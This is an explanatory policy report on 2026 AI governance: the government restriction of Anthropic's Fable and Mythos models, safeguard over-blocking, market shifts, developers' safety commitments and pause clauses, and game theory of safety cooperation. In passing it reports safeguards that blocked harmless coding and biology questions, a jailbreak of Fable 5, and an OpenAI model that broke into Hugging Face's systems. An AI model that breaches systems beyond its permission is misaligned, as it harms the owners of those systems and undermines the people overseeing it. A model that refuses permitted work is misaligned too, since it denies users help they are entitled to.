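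Foreign organizations that defend computer networks waited longer than American ones for Mythos 5. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had obtained an earlier Mythos model through Project Glasswing (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). But when the government let Mythos 5 return in late June, it admitted more than 100 American companies and federal agencies first (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 also went only to US organizations when it launched in September.

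Anthropic's fix for the reported jailbreak made Fable 5 block more harmless coding and debugging requests. The company did not say how often this happens, so the early evidence consists of complaints. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found coding tasks more restricted and basic biology questions blocked. The order can explain only the coding complaint, because the new classifier was for cybersecurity and Fable 5 already had its biology safeguards at launch.

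By September, Anthropic had undone much of this. It expected its new cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60 percent less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Its biology safeguards now blocked harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine 85 percent less often than at launch. About three months after the order, Anthropic was openly offering most of what Amazon's jailbreak had unlocked. This supports its claim that the jailbreak was minor, unless officials were worried about the bypass itself.

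Fable 5 also had a drawback for some businesses, which came from Anthropic's own policy rather than the government's order. Quartz (2026) reported that on June 9, three days before the order, Anthropic began storing all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, overriding agreements to keep none of these businesses' data. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Anthropic wanted to catch attackers who spread their work over many sessions and accounts.

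Many regulated businesses found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that came out of talks with more than 100 of them and keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable without any retention. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack. Large customers can evidently renegotiate safety measures they dislike, while individual programmers on monthly plans have to wait for the next update.

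Some products have reached Europe late or not at all. Meta postponed its AI assistant there in June 2024, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts, and launched a reduced version in March 2025. Meta also excluded people and companies based in the EU from its license for the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 family. Mistral released a downloadable model that could read images the same month Llama 3.2 came out, so Europeans had fewer models to choose from but could still get one with that capability.

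### Did the June order send customers to Chinese models?

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can send requests to many competing models. It counts the tokens (fragments of words) that each model handles. *Quantitative Analysis* used this data to argue that GLM, a family of open models from the Chinese developer Z.ai, took most of the share that Anthropic lost after the June 12 order.

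| Share of OpenRouter tokens | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

The figures don't support that conclusion very well. Anthropic's share peaked in the week it launched Fable 5. Compared with the week before the launch, it lost 1.5 percentage points, not 3.1. OpenRouter's total traffic also grew by a third, so Anthropic's own traffic rose by more than a fifth. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that the order did not affect, lost more share than Anthropic after mid-June.

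GLM's starting point of zero also seems wrong. In the study's daily figures, an older model, GLM-5.1, handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2 percent of the total. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 within days of the order, so the new model's popularity could have produced much of the rise even without the order.

Longer records suggest that American companies turned to Chinese models because of price. Quartz (2026) reports that these companies had sent more than 30 percent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since February 8, four months before the order, compared with 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025. An OpenRouter analyst said that open Chinese models cost 60 to 90 percent less than the leading American ones. Gordon reports an even wider gap between two models, with a million tokens of output costing $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable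 5.

DigitalToday reports that several US AI developers had also switched from flat subscriptions to charging by the token, and that customers such as Uber and Walmart responded by capping use or steering staff toward cheaper models. In July, after Fable 5 had returned, Chinese models' share of the tokens US companies used reached about 60 percent, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. The rise began months before the order, so the order can't be its main cause, though it may have persuaded some customers to try a Chinese model.

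Token counts also exaggerate the loss of business. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic handled only about 12 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but collected roughly half of the spending. Spending data from the finance company Ramp show a much smaller shift. Among its customers that buy AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July (Fortune, 2026). Jon Gordner, who runs a software startup, said in Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that a cheaper model isn't worth it if his team must spend weeks fixing its mistakes.

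The larger effect may come later and outside the United States. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Gordon, predicted that governments would reconsider which companies to rely on for national AI projects. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatile policy undercuts safety and governance worldwide. Both claims are plausible, but they date from the first three weeks after the order.

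The clearest transfer of business followed a different dispute, in which Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Rivals then took over most of the department's classified AI work.

### A measured case: Pornhub and XVideos

Economists and other social scientists have measured this kind of switching more carefully in another industry. Since 2023, 25 US states have required pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub, the largest, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked everyone in nearly all the other states, much as Anthropic cut off all its users in June 2026. Its main rival, XVideos, is based in the Czech Republic and ignored the laws.

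*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) compares Google searches in states with age-verification laws with an estimate of what they would have been without them. The estimate is based on trends in states that had no such law. Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51 percent, while those for XVideos rose by 48.1 percent and those for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by 23.6 percent. The team reran the analysis in hundreds of ways, and about 98 percent of the results agreed on the direction of the first two changes. The study appeared in a journal in 2026 as *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*.

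Pornhub's 51% drop in searches outweighed XVideos's 48% gain because Pornhub started with about three times as many searches. If XVideos had begun with 100 searches and Pornhub with 300, Pornhub would have lost 153 and XVideos would have gained 48. Total searches for the two sites would have fallen by 105, or about two-thirds of Pornhub's loss.

Better evidence comes from *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026), which tracked the browsing of about 550,000 people. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the top 25 sites, 50 were on sites that never complied. Of the other 50, 30 continued on compliant sites through VPNs, 10 moved to noncompliant sites, and only 10 ended. The compliant sites therefore lost about 40 percent of their users' time, half of it to rivals. Google's data can't place VPN users in the right state, but this study recorded visits whether or not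 people used a VPN. It inferred VPN use from the time people still spent on sites that had restricted access. Its main weaknesses are that it covered adults, while the laws aim to protect children, and that it missed private browsing.

These numbers don't apply directly to AI. Viewers can easily switch between free video sites, but a business that has built software around one model must test and adapt a replacement. Users also couldn't get around Anthropic's shutdown with a VPN, because it applied worldwide.

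The comparison fits best where users want exactly what a safeguard blocks, such as sexualized images or an uncensored companion, because they lose little by switching to a weaker model that provides it. Developers that are hard to reach may also benefit, as XVideos did. Tech Policy Press notes that downloadable models have so far escaped the export restrictions, partly because nobody can contain them after publication. The order worked on Anthropic because the company runs its models itself and could switch them off.

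A 10 percent fall in total use might count as modest progress if the aim is to reduce children's exposure to pornography. It would offer little protection if the danger came from a few determined attackers, since they have the strongest reason to switch to providers that don't comply.

### Investors and smaller developers

Investors disliked the uncertainty. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the new restrictions "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, because government delays could lower the value of AI labs. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said it was hard to build when the rules kept changing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that its plans faced the risk of another shutdown. But these are opinions about future prices. Z.ai's shares rose more than 30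 percent on the Monday after the order, but the company was also launching GLM-5.2.

Many formal rules don't apply to small developers, because California's law puts its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. A rule without such a threshold can be expensive. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), cited by Lang and colleagues, found that websites lost visits and revenue after the EU's data protection law took effect.

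Informal bargaining may be worse for small developers than a written law. OpenAI sent experts to Washington, and Anthropic promised research teams and computing power. A startup with a powerful model could hardly offer as much. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that established companies could capture the process so that only a few models pass through it. That hasn't been tested, since the companies known to have bargained over a release in June were among the largest in the field.

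### Licensing without published rules

Critics of the June interventions say the government created a licensing system while denying it. Adam Conner makes the fullest case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because the government acted arbitrarily and after the release.

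An ordinary licensing system publishes its criteria, explains its decisions and lets applicants appeal. The voluntary framework still has no public procedures, standards or definitions, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted in July. The letter to Anthropic gave no detailed reasons. The export control statute also exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual court review of agency actions.

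Secrecy makes favoritism hard to rule out. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holding back a company's release to help a competitor. He offers no evidence that either has happened, and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Transformer also reports a suspicion that officials were continuing their feud with Anthropic. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) suggests that the restrictions on GPT-5.6 weaken that theory, because they showed that Anthropic wasn't the only target.

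The administration replies that release decisions rest with the companies. Axios reported that the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. The administration's reply is legally correct about OpenAI but wrong about Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access. According to Bove, Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which fits David Sacks's account of how the dispute began. Other developers could reasonably conclude from the two cases that they should agree to the next request.

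Conner proposes that Congress keep the power to restrict a model but make it temporary, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. Anthropic also wants the rules written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers. Legislation like this seems better than leaving release decisions entirely to the companies, since even a critic of the June order might want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model quickly.

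### What regulators can learn from the differences

Case-by-case bargaining gives officials detailed knowledge of a few models, but it takes a lot of work. Anthropic dealt with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and several national security agencies within ten weeks. Axios reports that agencies sometimes disagreed. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a think tank, told Axios that fewer than 1 percent of people with doctorates in AI go into government, which leaves few experts to do this work. A source familiar with the Anthropic dispute thought an agreed scale for jailbreak severity might have prevented the export controls.

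A good argument for letting developers and governments try different approaches is that nobody knows the best way to govern AI, so a single early rule could lock in a bad method. Frazier says the federal government could have learned from the states, such as from Utah's supervised trials of AI products. Developers' experiments can help too. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule exposed a conflict between detecting attacks and protecting clients' data, and its customers helped find a way around it.

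The age-verification laws show how useful such variety can be. Because states adopted them at different times, researchers could estimate what the laws changed. The states also used different methods. Pornhub stayed in Louisiana, where the system revealed little more to a website than whether a visitor was over 18, but left most of the other states, which required more intrusive checks. Louisiana's method may therefore be better at keeping a compliant site open, but Louisiana was also the first state to act, so other differences could have mattered.

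Regulators would need comparable results to learn as much from AI developers. Anthropic's reductions of 60 and 85 percent are relative to its own earlier safeguards, so regulators can't tell from them whether Fable 5.1 blocks more harmless requests than GPT-5.6 or stops more dangerous ones. CAISI could find out by giving both models the same requests and counting the harmless ones each blocks and the dangerous ones each lets through. It could then publish the totals for customers and other governments to use, without revealing the prompts that got through.

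Variety in how developers comply is most valuable when a failed method does limited harm and the regulator can correct it. An overcautious classifier, for example, annoys programmers until the developer fixes it. But if a safeguard fails to stop someone from building a biological weapon, the weapon could harm people who never used the product, and stricter safeguards at other companies wouldn't protect them. For such risks, regulators have a strong reason to set a common minimum level of protection and let developers choose how to reach it.

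## Do developers keep the safety promises they make to governments?

Developers have a better record on promises they can meet by publishing a document or joining an industry group than on those that require security work or could delay a model. The true gap may be smaller, because researchers can usually score only what companies disclose. The most demanding promise, to stop development when safeguards are inadequate, has weakened since 2025, and several leading developers now make it depend on what their rivals do.

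### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two researchers independently scored all 16 signatories on every indicator, making 480 judgments each. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to December 31, 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described.

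The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
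| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Use AI on major social problems and educate the public | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score for protecting them is the lowest, at 17 percent if Palantir scores zero, as in the paper's summary, or 23 percent if it gets full marks, as in the detailed table.

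The highest average is misleading because companies that make no audio or images automatically received the points for marking them. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent. All 16 companies also earned a point for joining a safety forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. The point for sharing information with the government required more than membership, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned it.

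### What the scores miss

Anthropic's result for protecting weights shows how the scoring worked. The commitment has three indicators:

1. *Store the weights securely.* Anthropic earned the point because it had described controls that require two people, along with other protections for its weights.
2. *Run a program to detect threats from insiders.* It earned this point too, because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned one.
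3. *Limit access to staff whose jobs require it.* It got no point. The policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights.

Anthropic scored two points out of three (67 percent), one of the highest scores on this commitment. It may have lost the third point only because it didn't state that it limits who can access its weights. It probably does limit access, since it requires two people to approve sensitive actions.

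Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. They could fulfill the other commitments without publishing, and sometimes had good reason to, since a detailed account of a company's security could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company had disclosed enough to satisfy each of the three indicators, so other companies could probably disclose more without much danger.

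Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The team also excluded leaks and press reports, so the internal documents that later showed Meta approving romantic roleplay with children would not have counted against it.

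The scores also cannot show that a promise changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they might have done so without a promise because such reports are good advertising. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report what they have done about each commitment six months after making it. For the accord that company heads signed with President Trump in September 2026, that would be March 2027.

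A government can sometimes tell whether a company has kept a promise without any disclosure, because the government itself is supposed to receive what was promised. At Britain's Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet provided that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Officials would have known this from the start, before the public learned it from the press.

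### The Seoul commitments

The sixteen companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) made a promise that outsiders can check more easily. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a safety framework before a summit in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

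METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had proposed such frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published a framework by December 2025: 10 of the original 16 signatories, plus Magic and NVIDIA. Most of the 10 met the February 2025 deadline, although Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published only days before the summit and xAI's first version was a draft. The other six signatories, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, were not on the list.

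All 12 frameworks describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the framework. Eleven cover the security of model weights. The dangers they address most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Unlike the others, Cohere's framework concentrates on harms such as malware and illegal discrimination.

Fewer frameworks include the provisions needed to halt a model's development or deployment. METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight, though the companies differ across the three counts. Only six of the sixteen original signatories (Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had all three, so only those six had published something close to everything promised in Seoul.

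Even that count covers only what the documents contain, not whether the companies follow them. Publishing a framework is also a weaker sign of good faith now, because California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish one since January 2026.

### The 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, it collected evidence up to June 3 on nine companies and 37 indicators, ranging from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), covered eight companies and 35 indicators, with evidence up to November 8, 2025.

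| Company | Overall score, December 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework, 2025 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ → B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ → C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ → C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ → C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- → D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F → D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D+ → D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F → F |
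| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F in 2026 |

On this scale an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0. The small declines in the top three companies' scores mean very little, because the panel's membership changed and the institute added indicators on real-world incidents and military use. xAI's half-point drop is more substantial. Reviewers criticized its thin testing and the sexualized images made with Grok, and the company skipped the institute's survey for the first time.

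The grades measure how good the panel considers a company's safety practices, which is different from whether the company keeps its promises. Only a few indicators concern promises to governments, such as the Seoul commitments and the EU code of practice. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, which a developer could decline to do without breaking any promise.

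The institute's views may also affect the results. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panelists share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode, which has criticized OpenAI. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. This is a reasonable complaint about some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral and Z.ai, which both promised in Seoul to publish a framework, still had none two years later.

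The panel's written findings are more useful here than its grades. The panel concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. All four were among the six signatories with the fullest frameworks in December 2025; the index does not cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." Yet Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B-, apparently because the panel gave more weight to the framework's added detail and outside reviews than to the lost pledge.

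### How a promise can depend on rivals

A developer that pauses alone may fall behind a less careful one. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks all include clauses that address this concern, but the clauses work differently.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that allows it to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer builds or releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

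Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter. As quoted by PC Gamer, it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever the company couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic dropped that requirement on February 24, 2026, blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, commits the company to a delay in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace Anthropic's researchers or that come with a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

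- *Anthropic is clearly ahead.* If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- *Every competitor is careful.* If all rivals that have such a model, or soon will, can make that strong argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk and delay until it does.

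In a third situation, one rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. Since April 2026 the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, and Anthropic now writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 revision of its framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This clause is looser than OpenAI's because it has no comparable list of conditions. By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of the framework.

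The OpenAI and Anthropic clauses differ most when nobody knows how careful a rival is. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it can confirm that a rival lacks them, while Anthropic has to delay only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are safe or far behind. This uncertainty will be common because labs disclose little about their unreleased models.

### Are these clauses realistic, or do they empty the promise?

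Anthropic defends its change by arguing that society cares about the total risk from AI, not the risk from one company's models. In its view, if a careful developer stops and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, so a pause could make the world less safe. OpenAI's clause relies on a related idea, that safeguards on one model prevent less harm once a rival sells the same dangerous ability without them. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when it said other companies' models could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5.

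Anthropic's change to its policy can also be defended as more honest. If the company was never going to pause while rivals raced ahead, it is better for governments to know that in advance. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by one of the people at Anthropic who pushed for the change, says the policy always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. The post concedes that people still thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if others didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

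A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* rejects this account, arguing that if the promise had always depended on rivals, Anthropic could have written that into the policy. The commenter therefore calls the move from an unconditional to a conditional promise "massive." The wording PC Gamer quotes supports the commenter, because it mentions only Anthropic's own safety procedures. A general right to revise a policy also differs from a stated exception, which everyone can see before relying on the promise.

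The Seoul promise had no exception for rivals' behavior either. Because each company sets its own thresholds, it could perhaps argue that a risk becomes tolerable once a competitor has already created it. If a government accepted this argument, it could hold companies to very little of the promise, even through political pressure.

The Anthropic clauses are weakest in the situation that worries people most, a close race that includes a careless developer. Suppose Anthropic and one rival are careful, a second rival is not, and all three are about to build a highly capable model. The first promise wouldn't apply because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, nor would the second, because one competitor is careless. Anthropic would therefore have no specific duty to delay, however dangerous its own model was.

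Such clauses can also spread. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes outsiders who now see lab commitments as nearly worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. If every developer may relax its safeguards because another has, the least careful one sets the standard for all. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival slows this decline but doesn't prevent it, because a developer can easily be slightly more protective than a reckless rival.

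The realistic case is a strong argument against expecting one company to pause indefinitely, but a much weaker justification for letting a company judge its rivals in private. OpenAI's clause is better here because it requires a public announcement and evidence, which would at least let governments dispute the decision. Anthropic commissions outside reviews of its compliance and publishes a log of changes to its policy, but it decides for itself whether its rivals are careful enough.

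OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 suggests that a safety framework can still slow a developer down while its rivals keep going. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some work after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, not just before release. OpenAI suspended two weeks of one kind of training and kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold. The framework may not be the only reason for the pause, because another OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems and the company was under heavy scrutiny.

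OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level, and still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

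## Under what conditions do competing developers adopt the same safety practice?

A developer that takes a burdensome precaution alone can fall behind rivals that skip it. According to game theory, the main conditions for all of them to take it are that each can see what its rivals do and expects to be worse off if it skips the precaution. Two older industries faced the same problem, and the one with a regulator backing its rules appears to have done much better.

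### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to take a precaution, such as an extra month of testing before a release. Testing is expensive, but both companies are better off if both test than if neither does. The table gives their payoffs for each outcome in arbitrary units, with A's first.

| | B takes the precaution | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the precaution | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
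| A skips it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B takes a safety precaution, developer A gets a payoff of 5 by skipping it and 3 by taking it. If B skips it, A gets 1 by skipping it and 0 by taking it. Whatever B does, A does better by skipping the precaution, and the same is true of B. Both skip it and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both took it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the labs' reluctance to slow down alone.

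In this version of the game, A would gain 2 by skipping the precaution even if it were certain that B would take it. Trust therefore isn't enough to make A take the precaution, so the game itself has to change.

One possible change is repetition. Developers release models again and again, so suppose they play round after round with no known end. Each takes the precaution until the other skips it once, and from then on skips it forever. Let d be the value of the next round compared with this one. It is below 1 because companies prefer money now and because the contest might end. Taking the precaution every time is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. Skipping it is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Taking it is at least as good when:

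3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A developer that skips the precaution gains 2 once, then loses 2 in every later round. It therefore has reason to keep taking the precaution if it values the next round at least half as much as the current one.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder to sustain. If a developer's skipping stays hidden for two rounds, it collects 5 twice before the punishment starts. The condition becomes d² ≥ 0.5, which raises the threshold for d to about 0.71. At d = 0.6, taking the precaution every time is worth 7.5. Skipping is worth 6.5 if the rival notices at once, but 8.9 if the rival takes two rounds to notice.

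Repetition also fails to sustain cooperation if both developers know which round is the last. Neither can punish the other for skipping the safety practice in that round, so both skip it. They then have nothing to lose by skipping it in the round before, and so on back to the start. A developer may see the present round as the last if it expects whichever company first has some very powerful system to win outright. Even without a known end, both developers skipping every time remains a stable outcome, so the threat of retaliation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

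In a single round, the result changes if a developer that skips the precaution alone faces a penalty, such as losing customers who compare the two companies. A penalty above 2 leaves the lone skipper with less than 3. If the penalty is 3 and B takes the precaution, A gets 3 by taking it and 2 by skipping it. If B skips, A still does better by skipping. It is therefore stable for both developers to take the precaution or for both to skip it, and each only needs assurance that the other will take it. With a penalty of 3, A should take the precaution if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do so. A penalty of 5 lowers that figure to 25 percent.

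Fining every developer that skips the precaution works even better than penalizing only a developer that skips it alone. If both skip and each is fined 3, each ends up with −2, so each should take the precaution whatever the other does. A law can punish everyone who breaks it, while bad publicity probably works more like the penalty for skipping alone, because it mostly hurts a company that looks worse than its rivals.

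Shared harm deters developers from skipping a precaution less than a fine does, because an accident can also hurt the careful company. Suppose that if one or both developers skip the precaution, each developer's payoff falls by 3. A developer that skips it alone then gets 2, one that takes it alone gets −3, and if both skip it, each gets −2. A developer should then be careful if its rival is careful and careless if its rival is careless. The shared harm has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, in which each developer still needs reason to expect that the other will be careful.

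### Five ways to change the payoffs

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, analyzed a general version of this game. In their version, a developer compares the expected value of cooperating with that of not cooperating, given how likely it thinks the other developer is to cooperate. They identified five factors that favor cooperation, each of which corresponds to a number in the worked game.

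| Factor | Change in the worked game | What could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The rival seems more likely to take the precaution | Openness about plans and conduct |
| Shared upside | Both get more than 3 when both take it | Customers who pay more for safer products |
| Low exposure | A lone taker gets more than 0 | The same customers |
| Low advantage | A lone skipper gets less than 5 | Fines, liability or a less closely matched race |
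| Shared downside | Both get less than 1 when both skip it | Fines or liability that apply to everyone |

The factors affect one another. For example, fines that make cheating less profitable also give each developer more reason to trust the other.

Pharmaceutical companies also want to reach the market quickly, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive to sell. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

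"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" proposes four ways to help developers cooperate on safety: correcting false beliefs about the AI race, working together on research and engineering problems, opening development to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards. Correcting beliefs can matter as much as changing incentives. A developer that would take a precaution if it expected its rivals to do the same will skip it if it wrongly thinks they are reckless.

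Their analysis deliberately covers a pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They cite research on other markets where later entrants often did better, partly by learning from the leader's work. If that were true of AI, the payoff of 5 for being the only developer to skip the safety practice would shrink, and the dilemma might disappear.

They also acknowledge that real companies don't simply cooperate or defect. A company can invest a little or a lot in safety, neglect it by mistake, or misread what a rival has done. OpenAI and its critics, for example, disagreed about what one sentence of OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. Permanent retaliation would be dangerous in such a case, because a misunderstanding could end a useful practice for good.

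### When more information raises the danger

The best-known model of an AI race reached a surprising conclusion about openness. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has these parts:

- Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1.
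- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.
- If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins. At e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

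A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

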